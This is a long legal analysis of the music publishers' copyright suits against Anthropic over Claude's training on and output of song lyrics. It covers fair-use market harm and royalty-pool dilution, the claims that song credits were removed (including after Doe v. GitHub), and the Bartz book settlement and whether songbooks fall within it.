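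BMG could strengthen its claim by testing current models. If ordinary requests produced its lyrics, the claim would probably survive. If its investigators could get the lyrics only by defeating the guardrails, Anthropic would have a much better argument that the investigators, not the company, had caused the copying.

### The authors' claims over outputs

Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* tested these arguments, because neither group of authors had shown that a model gave users more than short extracts from their books. But Chhabria wrote that harm to the market for books would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate them or generate "substantially similar text", and the music publishers now quote that passage.

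The authors suing OpenAI in New York allege that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyright, because it produces detailed summaries of their novels and outlines for unauthorised sequels. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss that claim. He held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, which set out the plot and main characters at some length, substantially similar to the novel. He also considered ChatGPT's ideas for an alternative sequel to another of Martin's novels. He did not decide whether either output was fair use.

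As of early December 2026, Stein appears not to have ruled on whether those outputs infringe. Even a ruling for the authors would give the music publishers only limited help. Novelists can claim protection for a detailed plot and well-developed characters, so a summary may infringe even if it repeats few of the novel's sentences. Most songs have little plot to copy, and a summary of "Every Breath You Take" would hardly replace the lyric. The publishers' case over outputs therefore rests mainly on the lyrics' wording, so copying is easier to prove when Claude repeats the words, but the claim is weaker when it doesn't.

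## Harm to the market for songs

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of a use on the market for the copyrighted work, or on its value. In *Concord I*, the music publishers say Anthropic has harmed the market for their songs in three ways:

- **Replaced lyrics:** Claude gives a user the words to a song, so the user doesn't need a source that pays the publisher.
- **Dilution:** people use Claude to write new lyrics, and songs with those lyrics compete with the publishers' songs for listeners and money, even if they copy nothing.
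- **Lost training fees:** Anthropic trains Claude on lyrics without a licence, so the publisher misses out on a fee.

The publishers have much better evidence of replaced lyrics than the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had of replaced books. They also have a better argument about dilution because of the way streaming services pay for music. They have little advantage on training fees.

Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic must prove it. A court considers both the harm so far and what would happen to the market if many others did the same. Concord Music Group and the other publishers rely on *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a website that had used a photographer's pictures of a temporary lake in Death Valley. The photographer had licensed the pictures to similar sites, and the court reasoned that he would lose that business if every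 site could use them for free.

Courts consider what would happen to the market if every developer did the same thing as Anthropic, and the answer depends largely on how they define "the same thing". The publishers define it as training a model that outputs lyrics, which would probably ruin lyric licensing if every developer did it. Anthropic can define it as training a model and then adding guardrails. If every developer did that successfully, users would get very few complete lyrics.

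### The trade in lyrics

The aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch license lyrics from publishers and supply them to search engines such as Google and sites such as Lyrics.com. According to Concord Music Group, the publishers also license lyrics to Genius, to streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and to Facebook and YouTube. People use these services to look up a song's words, identify a song from a line they remember, or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request with their lyrics.

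The closest comparison with Claude is Google, which often shows a song's lyrics on its results page under a licence. Someone who asked Claude for the same lyrics could get them from Anthropic, which had no licence. If the law lets Anthropic do that without paying, Google has less reason to keep paying.

Judge Lee took a different view in March 2025, writing that lyric sites and aggregators "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). But she was considering only the effect of training, because the two sides had already reached an agreement about outputs. It is much harder to say that the services don't compete when the outputs include complete lyrics.

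It is less clear how much money the publishers have lost. A single visit to a lyric page earns very little, so Claude would have to divert a great many visits to reduce their income noticeably, and its guardrails have presumably reduced how many it diverts. At the October 2026 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer Sonal Mehta argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm involving Claude or any other large language model, EconoTimes reports. According to PayAuthors' summary, the publishers respond that harm need only be likely if the use became widespread. Their case would still be stronger if they could name a licensee that had demanded a lower price because of chatbots.

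The book trade has no close equivalent to lyric pages. Book publishers mostly sell complete works, in print or as e-books and audiobooks. They also license extracts, but few people look up a page of a novel the way they look up a chorus. Poems, recipes and dictionary entries are more like lyrics, because people often want one short text at a particular moment. The short extracts that Llama produced in *Kadrey* are no substitute for a book. A chatbot that recited a whole novel on request could cost the author a sale, which is worth far more than a visit to a lyric page, but neither group of authors had evidence that this had happened.

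The publishers also claim that Claude's altered lyrics replace the licences they sell for samples, remixes, karaoke, greeting cards and merchandise. This is plausible for a greeting card company, but less so for someone who asks Claude to rewrite a Beach Boys chorus for a friend's birthday and would never have paid for a licence. The claim is not much stronger for songs than for books, since authors also license adaptations of their work, such as translations, sequels and film versions.

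### Whether dilution counts as harm

Under Judge Chhabria's theory of dilution in *Kadrey*, a model trained on books lets people produce enormous numbers of new books with very little time or effort. Even if none of them infringes, readers may choose them over the books used in training, which reduces authors' sales and their incentive to write. He considered this "indirect substitution" highly relevant to disputes over AI training, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

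He recognised that earlier fair use cases had not treated dilution this way, but thought AI was different. Legal Newsline quotes him as writing that no other use "has anything near the potential to flood the market". According to Publishers Weekly, he thought dilution might spare well-known authors' sales but keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz* two days earlier. He had already seemed doubtful at the May 2025 hearing. When the authors' lawyer said AI could flood the market with cheap knockoffs, he pointed out that many mystery novels already have murders in common, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). In his ruling, he likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. He held that copyright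 law does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

Chhabria called the comparison "inapt", the Daily Journal reports, because a schoolchild who learns to write doesn't give everyone else the means to produce countless books. That answers Alsup's analogy but not his legal point. Alsup objected to counting lawful competition as harm at all, and competition doesn't become unlawful because there is a lot of it. Chhabria's better reply is that the authors were asking him to decide whether Meta could copy the old books without permission, not to stop the new ones, and the fourth factor directs a court to consider what that copying leads to.

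The US Copyright Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. The Office found that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data. It expected authors to face more competition for sales and audiences to have more trouble finding their work. It also relied on the wording of section 107, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the market and doesn't limit the kinds of effect that count. Lee can treat the report as expert advice, but it does not bind her.

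The most detailed reply comes from the Copyright Law Professors (2026), Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, in their brief supporting Anthropic. They make three main arguments:

1. The Constitution lets Congress give authors rights in their own writings. A country song's owner has no right to stop other people writing country songs, and counting that competition as harm would amount to giving the owner rights in the genre.
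2. New songs that copy nothing are protected speech. A rule that counts them against fair use because people made them with AI would discriminate against those speakers, in breach of the First Amendment.
3. The Copyright Act never mentions dilution, so a court should avoid an interpretation that raises these constitutional problems.

The argument about genres is the strongest, because the fourth factor can't cover every way one work reduces demand for another. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a parody so effective that nobody wants the original any more, a loss that does not count against the parodist. But the publishers are not claiming to own a genre. If they won, anyone could still write a country song, with or without AI, and Anthropic would owe the publishers for the copies it made of their songs. The free speech argument would matter more if a court ordered Anthropic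 to withdraw Claude, since that would prevent people from using it to write anything.

Dilution is also an odd kind of copyright harm because a licence wouldn't prevent it. If Anthropic had paid for every lyric, Claude could still write just as many new ones. The payment would compensate the publishers for the competition, and they could instead refuse to license their lyrics, but the law would not protect them from competition by a model trained on other people's lyrics.

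### The shared royalty pool

The publishers have adopted Chhabria's theory, which Complete Music Update describes as a toolkit for defeating fair use. They have an advantage over most authors because of how streaming services pay royalties. Spotify and similar services set aside part of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it according to each owner's share of the streams. More plays don't enlarge the pool unless the service also earns more.

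Suppose a service has a pool of $100 million for compositions and its users play 1 billion streams. A publisher whose songs get 10 million of those streams, or 1%, receives $1 million. The table shows what happens if AI songs then get 50 million streams, under three assumptions.

| Situation | Publisher's streams | All streams | Pool | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 10 million | 1,000 million | $100 million | $1,000,000 |
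| AI songs add 5% more streams | 10 million | 1,050 million | $100 million | About $952,000 |
| AI songs replace 5% of everyone's streams | 9.5 million | 1,000 million | $100 million | $950,000 |
| AI songs add 5% more streams and 5% more revenue | 10 million | 1,050 million | $105 million | $1,000,000 |

In the second row, the publisher loses about $48,000 even though people play its songs as often as before. An author who sells individual copies loses money to a new AI-written thriller only if somebody buys or reads it instead of the author's book. A publisher paid from a shared pool doesn't have to prove that any listener made such a choice.

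A fall in the value of each stream affects famous songs as much as those by beginners, even though fans of a famous band are unlikely to switch to an AI one. This matters because Chhabria thought dilution would mainly hurt unknown writers. That view could be a problem for the publishers, since *Concord I* concerns works by stars such as Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones.

Some authors are paid in a similar way. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited subscription service pays authors from a shared monthly fund, based on how many pages people read. A romance novelist who earns most of her income there could make much the same argument as a music publisher. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* never made that argument. They relied mostly on press reports of AI novels on Amazon, according to the Mass Law Blog, while Meta had data indicating that the release of Llama had not reduced their sales.

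The last row of the table is the main reason for caution, because the pool may grow enough to cover the loss if AI songs attract new subscribers or keep existing ones. An AI-written song also may not take money from the composition pool at all. US copyright requires a human author, so a song written entirely by a machine may have no copyright owner to pay. If a service left such songs out when it divided the pool, human songwriters would lose nothing from the extra streams. The copyright owner of a song with partly human lyrics or music could still claim a share.

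### Evidence of dilution, and the link to Claude

Anthropic's best evidence is a statement by Universal. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic's April 2026 motion quotes Universal telling investors in March that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement probably comes from a Universal presentation at an investor conference on 11 March, a transcript of which the Copyright Law Professors cite. On 23 March, Universal's publishing companies told Lee that AI lyrics were causing serious harm to the market for their songs.

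The two statements are hard but not impossible to reconcile. A loss is material to investors if it is large enough to affect their view of the company, and Universal could lose millions of dollars without changing that view. An individual songwriter would feel a much smaller loss. The publishers can also argue that the fourth factor covers future harm, and that a small problem in March 2026 may become a large one. Still, Universal is one of the companies best placed to notice dilution, since it receives royalties from every major streaming service. Its statement makes it difficult for the publishers to prove that much dilution had occurred by March 2026.

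The publishers' own evidence is more general. PayAuthors reports that they point to AI-generated songs crowding streaming platforms and charts. They also cite interviews that Anthropic conducted with Claude's users, in which creative professionals worried that streaming platforms would become saturated. The interviews are good evidence of musicians' fears, but they don't measure changes in royalties.

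Even proof that AI songs were taking royalties would not establish that Claude was responsible. The Mass Law Blog reads *Kadrey* as requiring plaintiffs to show that the defendant's own model produces competing works, that those works reach the market in large numbers, and that people choose them over the originals. Claude can write a complete lyric, but someone has to set it to music and release a recording before it can earn a streaming royalty. That person may use a music generator such as Suno, which can also write lyrics, so many AI songs on Spotify may have been made without Claude.

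Matt Oppenheim's figure of nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months is about 650 a day. Some users were probably writing a song to release, while others wanted a joke for a wedding speech. The publishers would need to know how many of the lyrics ended up in commercial songs. They could avoid part of this problem by relying on the test of widespread use, under which Lee would consider the combined effect of all text models trained on lyrics. She would still have to separate that effect from the effect of models trained on recordings.

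The example of an advertiser who gets a jingle from Claude avoids these difficulties. The advertiser can use the words directly, so the loss is easier to trace to a text model. But if the advertiser would otherwise have hired someone to write a new jingle, that songwriter loses the fee, and the publishers lose no sale of an existing song. The publishers need cases in which an advertiser would otherwise have licensed a song they own.

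The publishers also need to show that training on their songs made Claude better at writing songs. Claude might write them nearly as well if Anthropic had trained it only on old folk songs, poems and lyrics whose owners had agreed. Anthropic's claim that lyrics were a tiny part of the training data helps its case here. The publishers' dilution argument is stronger if Claude learned to write songs from their lyrics.

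### Fees for training licences

Both judges in the book cases rejected the argument that authors had lost licensing fees for training. Chhabria called the reasoning "circular", as Fenwick explains, and thought it would favour copyright owners in every fair use case. The problem is as follows:

1. An owner loses a training fee only if the developer needed a licence.
2. The developer needed a licence only if the training was not fair use.
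3. The owner therefore can't use the lost fee to prove that the training was not fair use, because the fee is lost only if that is already true.

Courts have dealt with the circularity by limiting which markets count. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) concerned a company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The federal appeals court in New York said that an owner could point to a market that was traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Journal publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central agency, so the lost fees counted. The music publishers cite that decision and *VHT v. Zillow*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that licences for a handful of photographs were enough to show that a market was more than hypothetical.

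Universal's deals with Udio and KLAY help the publishers meet that standard. BMG's August 2026 deal with Suno does too, though it came too late for the publishers' March motion. AI companies do pay for compositions, so Anthropic's claim that the publishers can't rely on a market for training licences is weaker than it would have been in 2023.

However, these companies make or work with music, whereas Anthropic sells a text model. The developer of a music generator may need permission for the model's outputs as well as its training, and a licence may cover both. Universal's deal with Udio and BMG's with Suno also accompanied settlements, and a company may pay to end or avoid a lawsuit even if it thinks it would win. The best evidence would be a licence in which the developer of a general-purpose text model paid for lyrics alone.

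The deals don't fully answer the circularity objection either. In *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), about a school choir's arrangement of pop songs, the Ninth Circuit held that an owner can't take over the market for a transformative use by selling licences for it. The deals with Udio and KLAY will therefore probably do little to help the publishers if Lee finds that training is highly transformative, and the publishers will be in a strong position even without them if she finds that it isn't transformative. The deals are most likely to matter if she thinks the question is close.

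A broader approach has some support. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Bibas counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data against the developer. The Copyright Office also thought lost licensing fees should count where a market exists or is likely to develop. But neither can override Ninth Circuit precedent.

The publishers' descriptions of the market are also hard to reconcile. They tell Lee that licensing for AI training is "already thriving and well established", but also that Anthropic is "destroying that market as it is still developing". Universal made its deals while Anthropic was training Claude without a licence, so Anthropic's conduct evidently did not stop other developers from paying. It may have lowered the price, but the publishers would need evidence of that.

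Book publishers can make the same argument. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers told Lee that unlicensed training interferes with copyright owners who are signing agreements with technology companies. Such deals therefore do little to distinguish songs from books.

### Why Lee refused an injunction

Lee had already considered the publishers' evidence of market harm in March 2025, when she refused to order Anthropic to stop training on their lyrics while *Concord I* continued. To get this preliminary injunction, the publishers had to show that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later could not repair. Lee gave several reasons for refusing, which Sookman quotes at length.

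The publishers wanted the order to cover a large and growing catalogue, which might include songs not yet written. Anthropic said it would be "virtually impossible" to keep an undefined library of lyrics out of its training data, TorrentFreak reports. Lee agreed that such an order would be hard to enforce, and she worried that it might cover songs the publishers did not control.

She also found too little evidence of harm from training:

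- **Reputation:** the publishers complained about missing credits and distorted lyrics, but those problems came from Claude's outputs, which the guardrails agreement already covered.
- **Existing licences:** they could not identify a deal they had lost or had been forced to renegotiate on worse terms.
- **Training licences:** they gave no details of how Anthropic's conduct had affected their negotiations with other developers.

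Lee added that the publishers were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether developers needed to pay. That is close to the circularity objection, although she was not ruling on fair use. She also held that money could compensate for any harm the publishers suffered.

Lee's decision on the injunction is a poor guide to how she will rule on the fourth factor. The publishers had to prove irreparable harm to get the injunction, whereas Anthropic has to prove its fair use defence, and ordinary financial losses count against that defence. Lee also now has evidence about Claude's outputs, which was irrelevant to a request about training alone. The deals with Udio and KLAY strengthen the publishers' argument that a licensing market exists, but they would make another injunction request harder to win, because a company that regularly sells training licences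 will have trouble arguing that money can't make up for the loss of one.

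## Removal of song credits and copyright notices

In all five suits they had brought against Anthropic by the end of August 2026, music publishers accuse the company of removing copyright management information (CMI), the credits and notices attached to a song. The claim rests on section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Crusey (2025) notes in *Section 1202(b) and AI* that plaintiffs seldom used this claim until recently. It is now common in suits against AI developers.

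Plaintiffs bring these claims partly for the money. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, separately from any damages for copying, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a loss. Courts have also generally let owners bring the claim without registering their copyright first. That matters more to a programmer or an amateur songwriter than to a large publisher, which routinely registers its songs.

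### What section 1202(b) forbids

On a licensed lyrics page, CMI normally includes the song's title, the names of its writers and publishers, the copyright notice and any terms of use for the lyric. A songbook usually prints the title and writers above the music and the notice at the foot of the song's first page. These details count as CMI only if they accompany the work, so some courts have refused to treat a general notice at the bottom of a website as CMI for everything on the site.

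The publishers rely on two of the acts that section 1202(b) forbids:

- **Removal:** intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission.
- **Distribution:** distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed or altered its CMI without permission.

For either act, a plaintiff must prove two states of mind, a requirement that some courts call "double scienter". The defendant must have removed the CMI on purpose or known that it had been removed, and must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Someone who trims a photographer's name off a print to fit a frame at home meets the first requirement but probably not the second.

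The Ninth Circuit enforced the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose software for property listings stripped their pictures of hidden data that could include their names. They lost because they could not show that the company had reason to know this would lead to infringement. But Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note, argues that courts have applied this intent requirement so lightly that it fails to limit the law's reach, especially for language models.

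### How a credit can drop out of training data

Suppose a licensed site has a page for "Eye of the Tiger". The title is at the top and the words are in the middle. Below them are the names of the writers, Frankie Sullivan and Jim Peterik, and a copyright notice. Menus, advertisements and links to other songs surround all this. A developer might process the page as follows:

1. A crawler downloads the page's code, which still contains all the credits.
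2. An extraction tool tries to separate the main text from the clutter. It may save the title in a separate field, discard the writers' names because they are on a short line of their own, and drop the notice along with the footer.
3. A filter deletes text that recurs on many pages. A notice that survived the extraction may disappear here, because the site prints almost the same one under thousands of songs.
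4. The developer converts the remaining text into tokens and trains the model on them.
5. A user asks the finished model for the song. The model can supply the credits only if it learned them from another copy or if enough of them survived on this page.

A songbook can lose its credits in much the same way. Developers often strip headers and footers when they convert a book to text, and a song's copyright notice is usually at the foot of a page.

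The publishers' main allegation is that Anthropic's co-founders compared two text-extraction programs, jusText and Newspaper, and chose Newspaper because it removed more CMI. Judge Lee's October 2025 order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes their example, a web page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. jusText kept all three, while Newspaper deleted them. The publishers say Anthropic considered this result "a significant improvement".

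There is also an innocent reason to prefer Newspaper, since a model learns very little about language from copyright notices and developers use both programs to remove clutter. The example doesn't show what either program would do to a page of lyrics, where nearly every line is short. But if the publishers have described the comparison correctly, the example is good evidence that Anthropic knew Newspaper removed copyright notices.

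### The claim in *Concord I*

Lee dismissed the CMI claim in March 2025 but let the publishers try again. She had accepted that they plausibly alleged that Claude's answers omitted CMI, so the claim probably failed mainly because they hadn't alleged enough about Anthropic's state of mind.

Anthropic attacked the amended claim on that point too. For the purposes of its motion, it did not dispute that it had removed CMI intentionally. It argued that the allegations about Newspaper showed at most that it wanted to remove the information, and not why. Lee disagreed in October 2025, reasoning roughly as follows:

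1. Some of Anthropic's co-founders allegedly knew that language models memorise "A LOT" of their training data and repeat it.
2. They therefore had reason to expect Claude to repeat the credits along with the lyrics, unless Anthropic removed them first.
3. Anthropic allegedly chose the program that removed them more thoroughly.
4. It therefore had reasonable grounds to know that removing the credits would conceal its own infringement.

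Anthropic had relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a judge of the same court dismissed a similar claim by book authors. Lee distinguished it because those authors had made only general allegations about infringement by ChatGPT's users and had not alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their books without CMI.

Anthropic's objection about motive only partly answers the claim, because the law requires reasonable grounds to know that removal would conceal infringement, not a wish to conceal it. A better objection is that the removal may not have concealed much. Anthropic's training data is private, so publishers wouldn't have seen the credits there even if they had been kept. Removing them could hide the copying only by affecting Claude's answers to users, and the publishers say that Claude often named the song it was reproducing. A title is CMI, and including it in an answer does little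 to hide where the words came from. The publishers' theory fits better when Claude reproduces lines, without credit, from a song the user never mentioned.

Anthropic has asked Lee to reject the claim on summary judgment, so it is now before her again. The publishers can no longer rely on allegations, and the choice of an extraction program doesn't prove that any particular work lost its CMI. The clearest proof would be a source page that credited one of the 499 songs and a version of that page in Anthropic's training data without the credits. The two would be easy to compare if Anthropic kept both.

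### A lyric printed without its music

Anthropic objects in *Concord II* that the publishers never alleged it had a full composition. This objection relies on a narrow reading of the DMCA under which, according to Music Business Worldwide, the ban on removing copyright management information applies only to complete works.

The objection is hard to reconcile with the publishers' allegations about songbooks. A page of sheet music can contain the whole composition, and Law360's summary of the publishers' response in August 2026 describes a suit over "sheet music and songbooks". But possessing the songbooks is not enough for this claim. If Anthropic never trained a commercial model on the pirated books, as it maintains, it may never have extracted their text or removed any credits from them. The publishers' evidence of removal concerns web pages, which mostly contain only lyrics.

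Anthropic's argument therefore matters most for an ordinary lyrics page. If the argument is right, a developer could delete Sullivan's and Peterik's names from the page for "Eye of the Tiger" without violating section 1202(b), because the page omits the tune. The same rule would let anyone remove a novelist's name from a sample chapter. It is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that, since copyright protects a substantial part of a work as well as the whole.

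The wording of section 1202(b) gives the argument some support, because it refers to "copies of works" and doesn't mention parts of works. Courts also have reason to be careful with a law that carries a large award for each violation. But a lyric can be a work in its own right. Bernie Taupin wrote the words to "Rocket Man" before Elton John set them to music. Anthropic could reply that the publishers chose to sue over compositions rather than separate lyrics. The result would then depend on how a publisher registered and pleaded its rights, which has little to do with whether removing a credit helped to hide infringement.

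Law360 reports that Lee dismissed claims in *Concord II* with leave to amend in November 2026. She may have accepted this argument, but by then she also had a new Ninth Circuit decision to apply.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

The Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026) on 16 September. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and share code. Many publish their code under open-source licences, which commonly let others reuse it if they include the author's name and copyright notice. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the AI coding tools Copilot and Codex. They alleged that Copilot had produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the required notices.

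The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim for failing an identicality requirement, under which the work that lacks the CMI must be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). Tigar allowed an immediate appeal. The only question for the Ninth Circuit is whether section 1202(b) contains such a requirement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*.

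The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal based on the meaning of removal. Judge Eric Miller wrote that Copilot and Codex do not remove CMI from a copy of an existing work but "instead create new works that never contained that information". A plaintiff must allege facts showing that CMI was removed or altered, and its absence from a similar work is not enough.

The court left some room for other claims. Similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, according to *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting the defendants. The court also declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory, about the material that went into the models. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

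In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also filed a brief. The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers had supported the programmers because authors and publishers bring the same kind of claim.

### What remains of the publishers' claims

Lee has to follow the decision, and it badly weakens the claim that Claude violates section 1202(b) whenever it outputs lyrics without credits. Proof that Claude repeats lyrics word for word is not enough to save the claim, because the programmers had also alleged nearly exact copying. It seems odd to call a complete copy of an old song a new work. The court's distinction makes more sense as a description of how the text is produced, because the model generates it token by token and nobody deletes the writer's name from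 an existing copy.

Bersh had proposed holding developers liable for outputs that exactly match the training data, since the loss of CMI is then clear and technically avoidable. That rule would have helped the publishers more, as many of the lyrics in their tests might have qualified. The Ninth Circuit instead requires evidence of removal, so even an exact match isn't enough on its own.

The claim about preparing the training data is stronger. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the programmers' version of it, and Lee's October 2025 ruling relied heavily on what Anthropic allegedly did to its datasets. The publishers could also argue that Anthropic removed the credits from the lyrics and then distributed those lyrics through Claude. But they would have to persuade Lee that Claude's answer is a copy from which Anthropic had removed the CMI, which is difficult after *GitHub*.

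Anthropic could try to extend *GitHub* to text extraction. An extraction program leaves the original page intact and writes the words to a new file, so Anthropic could argue that the new file never contained any credits. But most digital copying creates a new file, so that reading would leave very little for the law to cover. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an award against BuzzFeed for publishing a newspaper photograph with someone else's name in place of the photographer's, even though the newspaper's own copy still had the correct credit. Extracting a lyric seems closer to BuzzFeed's copying than to Copilot's writing of code, because the program copies the words directly from a page that credits the writers.

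The day after the *GitHub* ruling, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the ruling supported its position in *Concord I* and offered to file a short brief about it, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). It then used the decision against BMG. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim for newer Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged that CMI was removed from its compositions during training, or that Anthropic had the necessary states of mind. These objections now matter more because they address the part of the claim that *GitHub* left open.

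Plaintiffs are still suing over the removal of copyright management information (CMI). In October 2026 another music company sued Anthropic, alleging that it pirated songs to train Claude and removed their CMI, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

### The CMI claim in *Kadrey*

Unlike the *Bartz* authors, the *Kadrey* authors brought a CMI claim. In March 2025 Judge Chhabria let the claim proceed because they alleged that Llama was prone to repeating CMI unless Meta removed it from the training data, and that Meta had tried to prevent such outputs. Lee cited that ruling when she revived the music publishers' claim seven months later.

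By then the authors had lost their CMI claim against Meta. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on it on 27 June 2025, two days after he held that Meta's training was fair use. Section 1202(b) requires a connection to infringement, and fair use is not infringement, so removing CMI from the books could not have concealed any infringement in the training.

The same reasoning would hurt the music publishers if Lee finds that training on lyrics is fair use. But they would still have an argument that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked, because they have evidence that Claude reproduced whole songs. If those outputs infringed, the publishers could argue that when Anthropic removed the credits from its training data, it had reason to know that this would help conceal the later copying. They would then have to prove what Anthropic expected Claude to do with lyrics when it prepared the data, which may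 have been years before a user received any.

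## Who sues, what counts as one work, and what is at stake

The music publishers suing Anthropic are seeking statutory damages, which let an owner claim a sum for each infringed work without proving a loss. The total depends on how many works the plaintiffs can include in a suit, and on whether a songbook counts as one work or a hundred. The *Bartz* authors needed a class action to include 482,460 books, while the large music publishers control enough songs to sue for billions of dollars without a class action.

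### Why authors sue as a class

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. A judge must first certify the class. The plaintiffs must show, among other things, that there are too many members to join the suit individually, that the named plaintiffs will represent the rest properly, and that the questions all members share outweigh the individual ones. The outcome then binds every member who has not opted out. Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know* explains that this includes people who never received notice.

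Authors need this arrangement because a single book is rarely worth a federal lawsuit. The lawyers in *Bartz* estimated that the case would take about 34,000 hours, worth $27 million at their usual rates. No author would pay even a small part of that to recover $3,000. A publisher with 20,000 songs can spread the cost over all of them, and much of the evidence about Anthropic's conduct is the same for every song.

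Classes are hard to certify in copyright cases because each work has its own registration and contract history. In *Football Association Premier League v. YouTube* (2013), a federal judge in New York refused to certify a class that would have included music publishers, and called copyright claims "poor candidates for class-action treatment". Judge Alsup could certify the *Bartz* class because Anthropic had taken all the books from two known libraries, whose catalogues could be matched to registrations through ISBNs. He declined to certify a class for Books3, where the works were harder to identify. A class of song owners would have the further problem that many songs have several publishers, whose shares can change hands.

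Neither judge's ruling on training binds a class. Chhabria decided *Kadrey* before certifying one, and the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that Alsup certified the *Bartz* class only for piracy. Alsup's finding that training was fair use applies only to the three named authors, not to everyone in the settlement.

### The *Bartz* class and settlement

A book had to meet several conditions to be in the class, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out:

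- It was in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, which is Amazon's product number.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
- It was on a final Works List, which the two sides drew up so that nobody could dispute later which books the settlement covered.

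These conditions excluded most of the roughly seven million files that Anthropic had downloaded. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* attributes most of the reduction to foreign books and books without a US registration. Several Italian publishers asked the court to expand the list. Some American authors were left out because their publishers had failed to register their books, and Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost.

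The most substantial objections came from people outside the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The court held that these objectors had no standing, and that they kept their right to sue because the settlement didn't cover their books. That right may be worth little in practice, because an author who registered a book too late can't get statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss or a claim to a share of Anthropic's profits.

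Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each listed book before costs, and to destroy the pirated copies. In return, class members gave up their claims over past piracy and training. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Owners had opted out 1,802 books. She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million in fees, after they had first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. Two appeals are pending, but Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Status Report* (2026) says they concern only fees and don't delay the payments. One involves the *Concord* publishers' law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, which was left out of the fee award.

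Owners claimed 449,731 books, about 93% of the list. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per book, expected in the week of 23 November 2026 according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Anthropic must pay the final $450 million, plus interest, within 30 days of its stock market flotation, which took place in mid-November. After the remaining legal fees, that should add about $930 per book, for a total of roughly $3,140.

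For most trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the payment equally unless one of them proposes a different division based on their contract. Educational books have no default split. An author who self-published or has recovered the rights receives the full payment. If the claimants can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides.

### Whether the settlement covers songbooks

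The *Bartz* class could include songbooks, because its definition covers any work with an ISBN or ASIN and a timely registration, and the large songbook firms usually give their books ISBNs. Loose sheet music without either number would not qualify. The court's approval order doesn't single out songbooks in defining the class or answering objections. There appears to be no public account of how many songbooks are on the Works List, or of music publishers claiming for them or opting out.

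Even if a songbook is on the list, the owners of its songs may not be class members. The class consists of people who own the exclusive right to reproduce the listed book. A firm such as Hal Leonard may own the copyright in a collection but hold only licences for the songs. Its registration then normally covers only the collection and anything the firm added, such as new arrangements. A music publisher would have a better claim to be in the class if it owned both the book and the songs, as it might with a collection by one songwriter.

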